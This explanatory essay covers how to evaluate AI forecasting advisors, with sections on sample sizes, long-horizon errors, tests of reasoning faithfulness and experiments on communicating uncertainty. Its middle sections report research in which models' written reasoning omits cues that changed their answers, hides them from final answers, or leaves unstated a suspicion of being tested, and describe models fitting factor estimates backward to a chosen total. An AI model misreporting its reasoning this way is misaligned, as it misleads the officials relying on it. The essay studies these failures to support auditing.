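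Their figure is right for the case they describe. Write ε for the floor of 1%. When an event's true probability p is below the floor, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)². Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which the two agree, the gap is

ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033 per question.

This tiny gap has to show through the luck in both scores. Even for a perfect forecaster, the Brier score on a single question varies a great deal with the outcome, and under these assumptions its variance is 7/180. If F and G answer separate sets of N questions, the difference between their average scores has a variance of (7/90)/N. F has a 95% chance of coming out ahead when the expected gap is 1.645 times the standard deviation, so

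N = 1.645² × (7/90) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 1.9 trillion.

But the calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, and nothing forces a tester to do it that way. If they answer the same ones, they give identical forecasts on 99% of them, and all the luck on those questions cancels. Only events with a probability below 1% can separate them. The variance of the difference on each question falls from 7/90 to about ε⁴/3, and

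N = 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000.

The true number is about 100,000, a little higher than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that the difference in scores follows a bell curve. Of 100,000 questions, about 1,000 have a probability below 1%, and only about five of those events happen. Each one that happens worsens F's score more than G's, so G would score better overall if about ten happened instead of five. With so few events, that is somewhat more likely than a bell curve implies. Under the logarithmic score, the number is similar for shared questions, about 110,000, but about 2 billion for separate questions. Narayanan and Kapoor give roughly a hundred million for separate questions because they leave out constant factors.

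A person who spent ten minutes on each of 100,000 questions would need about eight years of full-time work. An AI could answer them much faster, if someone could supply that many questions with known outcomes. At 500 questions every two weeks, ForecastBench would take almost eight years to produce them. Past events can provide some of the questions, as long as the AI has access only to what people knew beforehand. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. A hundred questions about one financial crisis provide much less evidence than a hundred questions about unrelated events.

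Two real forecasters would also disagree about ordinary questions, so luck would affect the comparison much more than it does here. A tester can avoid this by looking only at the lowest forecasts. If an advisor gives a 1% probability to each of 300 events whose real probability is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none would happen. So a few hundred suitable questions can reveal an exaggeration this large, even though it hardly affects an average score.

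Very small probabilities take much more evidence to justify. A tester needs about 30,000 cases to tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million, because with fewer there is a good chance that the event won't occur at either risk level. An AI advisor that reports a risk of "one in a million" to a safety regulator is very unlikely to have a track record that supports it.

This also requires many rare events similar to the one the official is worried about. A thousand unlikely election results might show that an advisor is careful with small probabilities in elections, but they would be little evidence that its estimate of a dam failure is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection about forecasts of human extinction. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record would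 not be a good reason to believe that forecast.

### Questions a record doesn't cover

How similar the questions must be is a matter of judgment, but a good average can hide poor accuracy in one area. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched the rates at which events happened, but they were systematically biased in some consequential areas. An official should therefore ask for the advisor's results in her own field, even if that leaves far fewer questions to judge by.

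Differences in time horizon are harder to allow for. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) suggests that good short-term forecasters may learn the wrong habits for long-term questions. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a useful rule over three months but could mislead over thirty years. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots includes a version of this rule, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

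The best evidence on human forecasters comes from the 2022 tournament on existential risks, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made short-term and long-term forecasts. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on those 38 and their estimates of the risks by 2100. The short-term record therefore doesn't help an official choose between a high estimate and a low one, though it doesn't show that the accurate forecasters are wrong about 2100.

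Researchers can test AI systems' long-range forecasts without a long wait for the outcomes. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) had computer players play Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations grow, trade and fight. They stopped each game at turn 60, gave language models a report on it, and asked what would happen later. The average Brier score of nine models was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. A forecaster with no information who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the models did worse than that at 210 turns. They interpreted the reports accurately, since they made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself. A game with fixed rules is much simpler than the real world, but the result shows that an accuracy record for forecasts over one time span can be useless for forecasts over another.

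The same games revealed a failure that did not show up on yes/no questions. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for a range of possible values, such as how much gold a civilization would have. At 30 turns, models that did better on general AI tests also gave better forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.67. At 210 turns the correlation was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to do worse. They had noticed that growth was accelerating and raised the top of their range, but then a war or a collapse ended the growth. On yes/no questions about the same games, the more capable models still forecast better.

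Simulated epidemics helped isolate the cause. The more capable models again gave worse forecasts when infections grew exponentially and then fell after a public-health measure, but they gave better forecasts when growth was linear before a similar fall. The pattern also appeared when models forecast American measles outbreaks several months ahead, using records from 1928 to 1962.

In most of these tests the models saw only unlabeled numbers. Telling them the subject sometimes helped, reversing the pattern for COVID-19 but making no difference for hyperinflation. A commercial system that researches each question might avoid the mistake. Still, a health official planning hospital beds needs to know how bad an outbreak could get, and she couldn't tell from a record of yes/no forecasts that the advisor's upper limit is unreliable.

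Officials also ask what would happen if they acted, but most records contain no such questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

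Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. A government might be most likely to pay for air cleaners in schools after a terrible winter of infections. The chance of a halving given that it pays could then be low, even if the air cleaners work well. The official wants to know the effect of paying, with everything else the same. Nobody can observe this for a single real decision, but it can be observed in a game. Lee and colleagues copy a saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and play on from there. So far they have tried only two such changes.

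Forecasts about new technology combine several of these difficulties. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Forecasters with excellent records on politics and economics made these estimates, and nothing in those records suggested that they would miss these developments.

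The 7% estimate for colds has the same weaknesses. It is a forecast for fourteen years from now, concerns a kind of drug that doesn't exist yet, and depends partly on how much AI speeds up medical research. The official could infer from hundreds of good forecasts about next quarter's inflation and next month's elections that the system generally reads evidence carefully and doesn't exaggerate. But she would still need to hear its reasons for the 40% chance that such a drug arrives in time.

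## Tests of whether an AI's reasons account for its number

The system's reasons for the 40% would help the official only if they had influenced the figure. A language model can write four sensible paragraphs about viruses and nasal sprays to go with almost any number, including one it copied from a website.

### Planted cues

Nobody can see directly why a model gave an answer, so researchers add a possible cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, and ask again with a cue that points to one of the wrong options. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention the cue.

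In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic ran this test on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude's chain of thought acknowledged the cue in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

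Young then tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. One cue was a statement that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer, another that the model itself had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, and a third that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key. A separate AI read the reasoning and judged whether the model acknowledged depending on the cue. It found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases it judged, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not acknowledge the cue noticeably more often.

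These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue 74.8% of the time in Young's version, almost twice its earlier rate, perhaps because his cues were more explicit and his standard for an acknowledgment was looser. Some of the switches may also have been accidents, since any change to a prompt can change an answer the model was unsure of. One of Young's cues only reordered the options so that the target came first, and models switched to the target in 186 of about 6,000 runs. If accidents were that common with every cue, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 switches that followed the claim about an earlier conversation. Excluding them would raise the acknowledgment rate for that cue, which was the lowest, from 35.5% to about 50%.

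The measured rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgment. For the professor's opinion, the AI judge found one in 53.9% of cases. A second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained a phrase such as "the professor believes", found one in 97.3%. So the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't acknowledge that the answer depended on his opinion. A forecast's rationale can have the same defect if it lists a prediction market among 212 sources when the number is simply the market's price.

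An official usually receives only the final text, which reveals less than the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the cue appeared in the chain of thought about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, anyone who audits a forecast should ask for the chain of thought as well as the rationale.

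Forecasters mostly use cues that help, and models may mention these cues least often. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

These experiments used questions with known answers, but an agency could adapt the method to forecasts. Its staff could ask the AI the colds question ten times as usual, then ten times with an invented expert estimate of 25% among the search results. If the average forecast rises from 7% to 12% and the rationales never mention the expert's estimate, they have omitted something that affected the forecast.

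### Reading the model's internal activity

Even the full chain of thought may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore wants to inspect activations, the numbers a network computes between reading its input and producing its output.

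Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into text. One copy of the model turns a set of activations into a few paragraphs, and a second copy reconstructs the activations from those paragraphs alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the text has to carry much of the information in the activations. In the versions they tested, the reconstruction captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

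Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the text described something that affected the output, because accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the text is true. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the translation of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the translation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is better evidence than asking the model what it had planned, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the effect.

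The method has also found thoughts that models didn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a safety test that involved writing code, the translations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though its written reasoning never mentioned this. In ordinary use, they showed such signs less than 1% of the time.

A similar check might reveal that a forecaster was relying on a market price it never mentioned. But the translations sometimes contain made-up details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each set of activations. It requires access to the network's internals, so a developer could use it for occasional audits of an AI advisor, but a government department that only subscribes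 to one could not.

### Questions whose answers must fit together

Researchers can also catch unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one sign of it, in which a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers trade places, even though each argument could look convincing alone. The paper reports that reasoning models are generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

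Probabilities allow a finer test because they have to obey arithmetic. The Dutch book argument shows that incoherent probabilities can lose money whatever happens, and they also lose accuracy. Suppose an advisor gives a 5% chance that infections halve by 2040. In a separate session, it gives a 7% chance that infections halve and official statistics confirm it. The second event can't be more likely than the first, since every confirmed halving is a halving. Changing both forecasts to 6% lowers the sum of their Brier scores in every case:

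| What happens | Score with 5% and 7% | Score with 6% and 6% |
|---|---|---|
| No halving | 0.0074 | 0.0072 |
| A halving that statistics don't confirm | 0.9074 | 0.8872 |
| A halving that statistics confirm | 1.7674 | 1.7672 |

The new forecasts are coherent but not necessarily good, because they imply that statistics would be certain to confirm any halving.

For a contradiction like this one, or when the probabilities of an event and its opposite don't add up to 100%, the guaranteed improvement is half the square of the gap. That is 0.0002 for a gap of 2 points and 0.02 for a gap of 20 points, in total across the two questions. Small contradictions therefore do little harm to accuracy, which fits the tiny gains FutureSearch got from removing them.

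Early language-model forecasters could fail the simplest version of the test. One from 2024 generally gave an event and its opposite probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. Some indirect evidence suggests that newer models are steadier. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between gambles while varying details that shouldn't matter. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 made nearly the same choices whichever gamble came first, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 often changed theirs. Asking for an explanation also changed choices, mostly among conversational models, so a model may give a different forecast when it is asked for reasons. However, the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, and steady choices don't guarantee coherent forecasts.

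Linked questions can also show whether a stated reason affected the forecast. For example, one of FutureSearch's reasons for the 7% was the difficulty of demonstrating a halving. The official's staff could ask the question again, adding the condition that a national survey will measure infections reliably. The probability should rise if that reason mattered. If it stays at 7% over repeated runs, the reason had little or no influence. Rounding to whole percentages could hide a small effect, so the staff should ask for decimals if the system can provide them.

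### Whether good reasons go with good forecasts

A rationale that played no part in producing a number could still be informative if good rationales tend to accompany accurate numbers. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, looked for such a link in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They collected 55,463 rationales by taking the first one each person wrote on each yes/no question and excluding very short ones. GPT-4o scored each from 0 to 2 on sixty reasoning patterns. They expected some patterns, such as the use of base rates, to go with accuracy, and others, such as extreme confidence and reliance on gut feeling, to go with error. A statistical model combined the scores into one measure of quality.

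That measure had a correlation of 0.19 with a single forecast's accuracy relative to other people's recent forecasts on the same question. It therefore accounted for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy (0.19 squared). Its correlation with a person's accuracy over a whole season was much higher, at 0.51, because luck matters less over many questions. When Karvetski and colleagues used one season to predict the next, rationale quality was slightly better than past accuracy at identifying good forecasts (0.16 against 0.13), but past accuracy was better at identifying good forecasters (0.70 against 0.55).

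The measure was mainly useful for identifying bad forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine groups, from the worst rationales to the best. Accuracy improved sharply across the lowest three groups and only slightly across the rest. So a poor rationale is a reason to distrust a number, but an excellent one is hardly more reassuring than an average one.

People who rate rationales may reward the wrong qualities. In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated 5,190 of the rationales without seeing the probabilities. Their ratings correlated only 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the AI-based measure. They favored long rationales (a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count), though length was almost unrelated to accuracy, and they barely penalized extreme confidence. In a later experiment with different questions, however, human ratings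 did slightly better than the AI-based measure on single forecasts.

All these rationales came from people, and the results may not carry over to AI advisors. Someone who looks up a base rate has probably put some work into the question, which could be why people who do so tend to be more accurate. A language model can easily add a base rate, a counterargument and a note of caution to any forecast. Karvetski and colleagues also warn that even people's rationales may be justifications they came up with after making their forecasts.

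The study can't show whether forecasters who publish a calculation are more accurate, because almost nobody published one. Forecasters broke the question into parts to estimate separately, or tested how much the answer depended on an assumption, in fewer than 1% of the rationales, so the researchers dropped both patterns from the analysis.

Reading a rationale can still reveal specific mistakes. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four language models 150 questions, first without news and then with up to ten excerpts from articles published before each question opened. News helped in some areas and hurt in others. With news, GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 10 to 17 on 25 finance questions, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 17 to 10 on 25 entertainment questions. GPT-5, the newest of the four, did at least as well with news in every area, but never gained more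 than two correct answers in any of them.

Karkar and Chopra explain the failures with three examples:

- *Rumor.* One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. A model correctly answered no without news, citing precedent and the slowness of policy. It switched to yes after reading headlines that such tariffs were likely.
- *Drifting definitions.* Another question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, the model correctly took MATS to be an academic program. The articles were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered about that instead.
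- *Recency bias.* Asked whether the S&P 500 stock index would be above 6,050 on June 13, a model gave up a correct no after reading several days of coverage about record highs.

Single examples don't show how common these errors are. The study's Brier scores are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had been on the same side of 50% as its answers, its score could have been no worse than 0.34. The prompt asked for a "confidence score", and the model probably gave its confidence in its own answer, which the researchers scored as the probability of a yes.

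Still, anyone who reads the rationale can see the trucking show immediately, but could not detect it from the number alone. The tariff error is harder to find, because the reader has to check whether the articles reported a decision or only a possibility.

### Models fitted to a number

With an exposed model, the reader can multiply 0.4 by 0.5 by 0.35 and get 7% without having to trust the AI's description of its own thinking. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a computer program and the program calculates the answer, so the explanation is faithful by construction. The method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into a program. In a forecast about colds, it would cover only the arithmetic, and the 40% would still come from the language model.

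The AI might also have started with the 7% and then chosen factors that produce it. Many sets of factors do, and they have very different implications. The last column shows what each would predict if a good enough product arrived and the other factors stayed the same:

| Good enough product | Approval and mass production | Sufficient use and proof | Forecast now | Forecast once the product exists |
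|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 35% | 7% | 17.5% |
| 20% | 70% | 50% | 7% | 35% |
| 70% | 25% | 40% | 7% | 10% |

If the 7% came from a forecaster with a good record, it may be sound whichever row the AI presents. But the official wanted the model so she could work out what would change the forecast, and a model built backward from the 7% may give her the wrong answer. Rerunning the calculation won't expose the problem, because the arithmetic is correct in every row.

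The most direct safeguard is to fix the inputs before anyone sees the output. Separate sessions of the AI can each estimate one factor, without seeing the other factors or any overall forecast, and an ordinary program can then record the answers and multiply them. Each question has to include its condition, such as "if a good enough product exists". Telling a single session to choose the factors first isn't enough, because a capable model can multiply three numbers without writing anything down, and so could still choose factors that fit a forecast. Separate sessions may also make the reasoning more faithful. Young cites research by Radhakrishnan and colleagues in which breaking a question into subquestions had this effect.

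Another session can forecast the whole event directly. If it gives 7% and the factors multiply to 12%, the advisor should report both numbers so the official's staff can investigate the gap. The cause might be a link between the steps, a way the event could happen that the factors leave out, or a poor guess. If the advisor quietly adjusts the factors until the two numbers agree, the staff won't know there was a gap to investigate.

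With an existing model, the staff can change one input and see how the AI adjusts the others. They might tell the AI that the leading drug has failed its trial and ask it to revise the model. Suppose it lowers the first factor from 40% to 20%, but raises the second from 50% to 70% and the third from 35% to 50%. The forecast is still 7%, which suggests that the AI chose the new factors to keep the total the same. Some change in the later factors could be legitimate because the steps are linked, but it's hard to see why a failed trial would make approval and use so much more likely.

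The planted-cue test also works here. If the staff mention in one session that the minister expects 20%, and every factor comes out a little higher than before, the model partly reflects the minister's opinion.

A second system can rebuild the model from the same question and sources without seeing the first system's factors. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, because systems from different companies may share the same mistakes. When Ge and colleagues compared leading reasoning models, the correlations between their choices of gambles were above 0.8, and mostly around 0.9 or higher. Disagreement about the reasons can be more useful. If both systems forecast 7%, but one doubts that the product will ever exist and the other doubts that regulators will approve it, the official knows that they reached the same number through incompatible accounts, and she can ask a virologist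 and a regulator which account is closer to the truth.

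## Experiments on how people use numbers, words and ranges

An accurate probability with honest reasons is of little use to an official who misreads it, disbelieves it or acts on it badly. Psychologists have tested how students and members of the public respond to numbers, words and ranges. The estimates in these experiments usually come from a scientific body, a government office, a human advisor or a simple statistical model. Experiments that use AI advice or have officials as participants are a separate body of work.

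Researchers measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Understanding is how closely the reader's idea of the probability matches what the advisor meant. Trust is how reliable she considers the number or its source. Reliance is how far her decision follows the advice. Decision quality is whether she picks the best option, given the probability and the costs. A format can raise one of these and lower another. If she follows a bad forecast because it came with a range, her reliance goes up and her decision gets worse.

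### Understanding: what readers take "very likely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, usually expresses probabilities in words. Its likelihood scale gives each term a numerical meaning:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% |
| Very likely | above 90% |
| Likely | above 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
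| Unlikely | below 33% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high, rates confidence in a finding by the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and by how far experts agree. On these scales, a 7% chance of halving respiratory infections would be "very unlikely", probably with low confidence, since nobody has yet made a drug against so many viruses. Lohn's two experts, who both gave 25%, would choose "unlikely", but one would add high confidence and the other very low confidence. The panel's 2007 report blurred the distinction between confidence and likelihood by defining confidence as a chance too, with "high confidence" meaning about 8 out of 10, but the panel dropped those numbers in 2010.

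In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the panel's likelihood terms. They recruited 223 people at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave the probability they thought the panel meant. One group saw only the words. A second group could also look up the panel's definitions, and two more groups saw a numerical range beside every term.

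When the sentences contained no numbers, 53% of the estimates fell outside the panel's definition of the term, compared with 41% when numbers were included. Most errors were towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median reading of "very unlikely", which the panel defined as below 10%, was 33% without numbers and 17% with them. Being able to look up the definitions helped only slightly.

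The test may have caused some of the confusion. To get enough sentences for each term, the researchers rewrote four sentences, and three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" ended up with a double negative, such as that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. But people also misread the sentences with "very likely", which had no double negatives.

Budescu, Por and colleagues collected 25 samples in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. According to Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, the almost 11,000 responses showed that readers in every sample, as in Illinois, interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC defines them. Putting numbers beside the words again brought readers' interpretations closer to the definitions, and it made the terms' meanings more similar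 across languages.

Budescu also wants the panel to redefine its terms to match ordinary usage. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues derived new boundaries from how Americans use the words. About 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations matched these, compared with 26% for the panel's own. Some of this gain arises because the new ranges for the extreme terms are wider and so easier to match. An AI advisor that already has a number can avoid such mismatches by reporting it, with a word beside it if the reader wants one.

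Readers also notice how precise the numbers are. Budescu and colleagues gave one group a range only 5 points wide for "very likely", then asked participants for the lowest and highest probabilities the authors might have meant. The two answers were typically 11 points apart in this group and 23 points apart among participants who saw the panel's wider definition.

A number can still mislead if the event it refers to is vague. Participants read "likely" as a higher probability when it described the "most extreme" hot nights than when it described a specific rise in sea level. Other differences between the sentences might explain this, but Budescu and colleagues sensibly recommend defining the event first.

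### Trust: a range costs little, vague words cost more

Advisors often omit uncertainty because they expect it to damage their credibility. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 participants in total, that tested whether it does. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure with a statement that it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

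To compare such effects, psychologists divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. They usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Across the four experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure (a drop of 0.03), while the verbal statement lowered that trust by 0.21.

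The same team then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, showing readers one of three versions of an article on unemployment. 1,531 readers answered questions about it. Those who saw a rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% thought the figure was less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but they trusted it about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for COVID-19 statistics from a survey experiment with 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but not in its source.

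Readers therefore trust a single figure slightly more than a figure with a range, but they trust a figure with a range much more than one with a vague warning. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that a small loss of trust may even be appropriate if readers had assumed the figure was exact.

Giving a range alongside a figure seems safer than giving the range alone. One experiment described a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly reduce trust, but giving the range alone did, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Adding "±99,000" to the figure also significantly reduced trust, though it conveys the same range. The next experiment found no significant loss of trust from the "±" format, so the notation may not matter much.

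Readers seem to react more to whether a range is given than to how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, participants' ratings of its uncertainty did not change significantly, perhaps because they didn't know what counts as a wide range for unemployment. An official who sees "3% to 15%" may have the same difficulty, and it might help her to know how wide the advisor's ranges usually are.

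Average effects also hide disagreement between readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older research on environmental risks in which 25 to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

### Reliance: an interval persuades even when the advice is bad

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, a 2018 paper by Gaertig and Simmons, reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. The studies examined both whether people say they trust an uncertain forecast and whether they use it, since people may say they trust a forecast and still ignore it. People preferred confident advisors to advisors who were "not sure", but they didn't object to advice that contained a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one result was more likely than another. The one exception,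 according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that they disliked it when a confident advisor added "probably". An advisor can therefore be confident about its method and open about how uncertain the result is.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, measured how people use advice. In 12 experiments, 17,615 participants predicted sports results, COVID-19 deaths or other people's survey answers, with small cash prizes for accuracy. They made their own prediction, then saw an advisor's best guess, with or without a confidence interval. The advisor was a statistical model in ten experiments and a person in two.

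In most of the experiments, participants chose which prediction to submit. Adding an interval to the advisor's prediction raised the share who chose it by about 3 percentage points. In the largest experiment, on American football, the share rose from 30.4% to 33.1%. When a human advisor estimated survey answers, it rose from 35% to 41%.

For COVID-19 deaths, Gaertig and Simmons measured how far people moved towards the advice:

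weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (advisor's prediction − first prediction)

Someone who first estimates 160,000 deaths, sees a forecast of 146,000 and revises to 153,000 has moved halfway to the forecast, so the weight on the forecast is 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 when the forecast had no interval and 0.52 when it had one.

Relying more on the advisor usually helped participants in these experiments, because the advisor's predictions were mostly better than their own. But in one baseball experiment the human advisor's predictions were random numbers, and adding an interval still raised the share of people who used them from 31% to 35%. In another, some participants received good forecasts and others received forecasts that the researchers had made worse by adding random errors. People used the good forecasts more often, so they could partly tell the difference.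 Adding an interval had about the same small effect in both groups, so it didn't help people tell good forecasts from bad ones. A developer could therefore make an AI advisor more persuasive by adding ranges, even if the ranges were unrelated to its actual errors.

Some of the effect is sensible, though, because an interval helps people recognize when their own guess is far off. In the experiment on survey answers, people whose guess lay outside a 95% interval switched to the advisor's guess 46% of the time, compared with 36% for similar people who never saw the interval. People whose guess lay inside it became, if anything, less likely to switch. If the official expected a 30% chance of a halving, a range of 3% to 15% would show her that she and the advisor seriously disagree. The interval's width again made no difference overall, as people accepted the human advisor's advice 41% of the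 time with either a 75% interval or a wider 95% one.

In these experiments, people relied most on advice that gave a best guess with an interval, but in older studies cited by Gaertig and Simmons, people tended to choose advisors who gave more precise estimates. Rude (2023) asks whether this conflict depends on the kind of uncertainty people think the advisor is expressing. They may accept uncertainty that comes from chance, as in a football game, but see ignorance of the subject as incompetence. If so, results from sports may overstate how well people would receive intervals from an advisor on new drugs, where most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

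### Decision quality: 120 nights of road salt

Joslyn and LeClerc gave students a task with a known best answer, because trust ratings can't show whether a decision is good. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012) reports their main finding, and LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) describes three experiments in detail.

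Each student managed road maintenance for a town over 120 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in game money. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, in which case the penalty was $6,000. Salting therefore pays when the chance of freezing is above

1,000 / 6,000 ≈ 16.7%.

In the first experiment, every student saw a forecast temperature. One group saw nothing else, and a second also saw a computer's recommendation on whether to salt. A third saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a fourth saw it as a number of days out of 100. LeClerc calculated how much each student's choices would lose on average compared with the best possible choices. These are the results for the 150 students who began with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts:

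| Added to the temperature | Expected loss per night | Trust (1 to 5) | Failures to salt at a 17–23% chance of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.1 | 51% |
| Recommendation | $293 | 2.2 | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.6 | 65% |
| Days out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 | 54% |

The two probability formats cut the loss by about a third, an effect of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. They also raised trust, although ranges slightly lowered it in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. Feedback may explain the difference, because the students learned the actual temperature after every decision. A forecast of 34°F looks wrong if the temperature falls to 30°F, but a 25% chance of freezing does not.

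The recommendation was useless, which is surprising because a student who always followed it would have made the best choice every night. It often recommended salt when the probability of freezing was fairly low, so most of its warnings looked like false alarms. In the more accurate set of forecasts, it recommended salt on 42 nights, and 25 of them stayed above freezing. Students followed it for only three nights on average before abandoning it.

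LeClerc then tried explaining the recommendation to a new group of students. Some learned how the computer arrived at the 17% threshold, and others read that following its advice would give better results in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved decisions or trust. But the students who learned about the threshold still didn't see the chance of freezing, so they couldn't use the threshold to check the recommendation. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether showing the reasoning behind a recommendation helps.

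In a third experiment, students given both the probability and the recommendation did better than students given only the temperature, by $67 to $87 a night. LeClerc concludes that the combination works best. However, the experiment had no group with only the probability, and *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) had reported that the recommendation added no further improvement. The results better support the conclusion that a probability helps more than a temperature or a recommendation alone.

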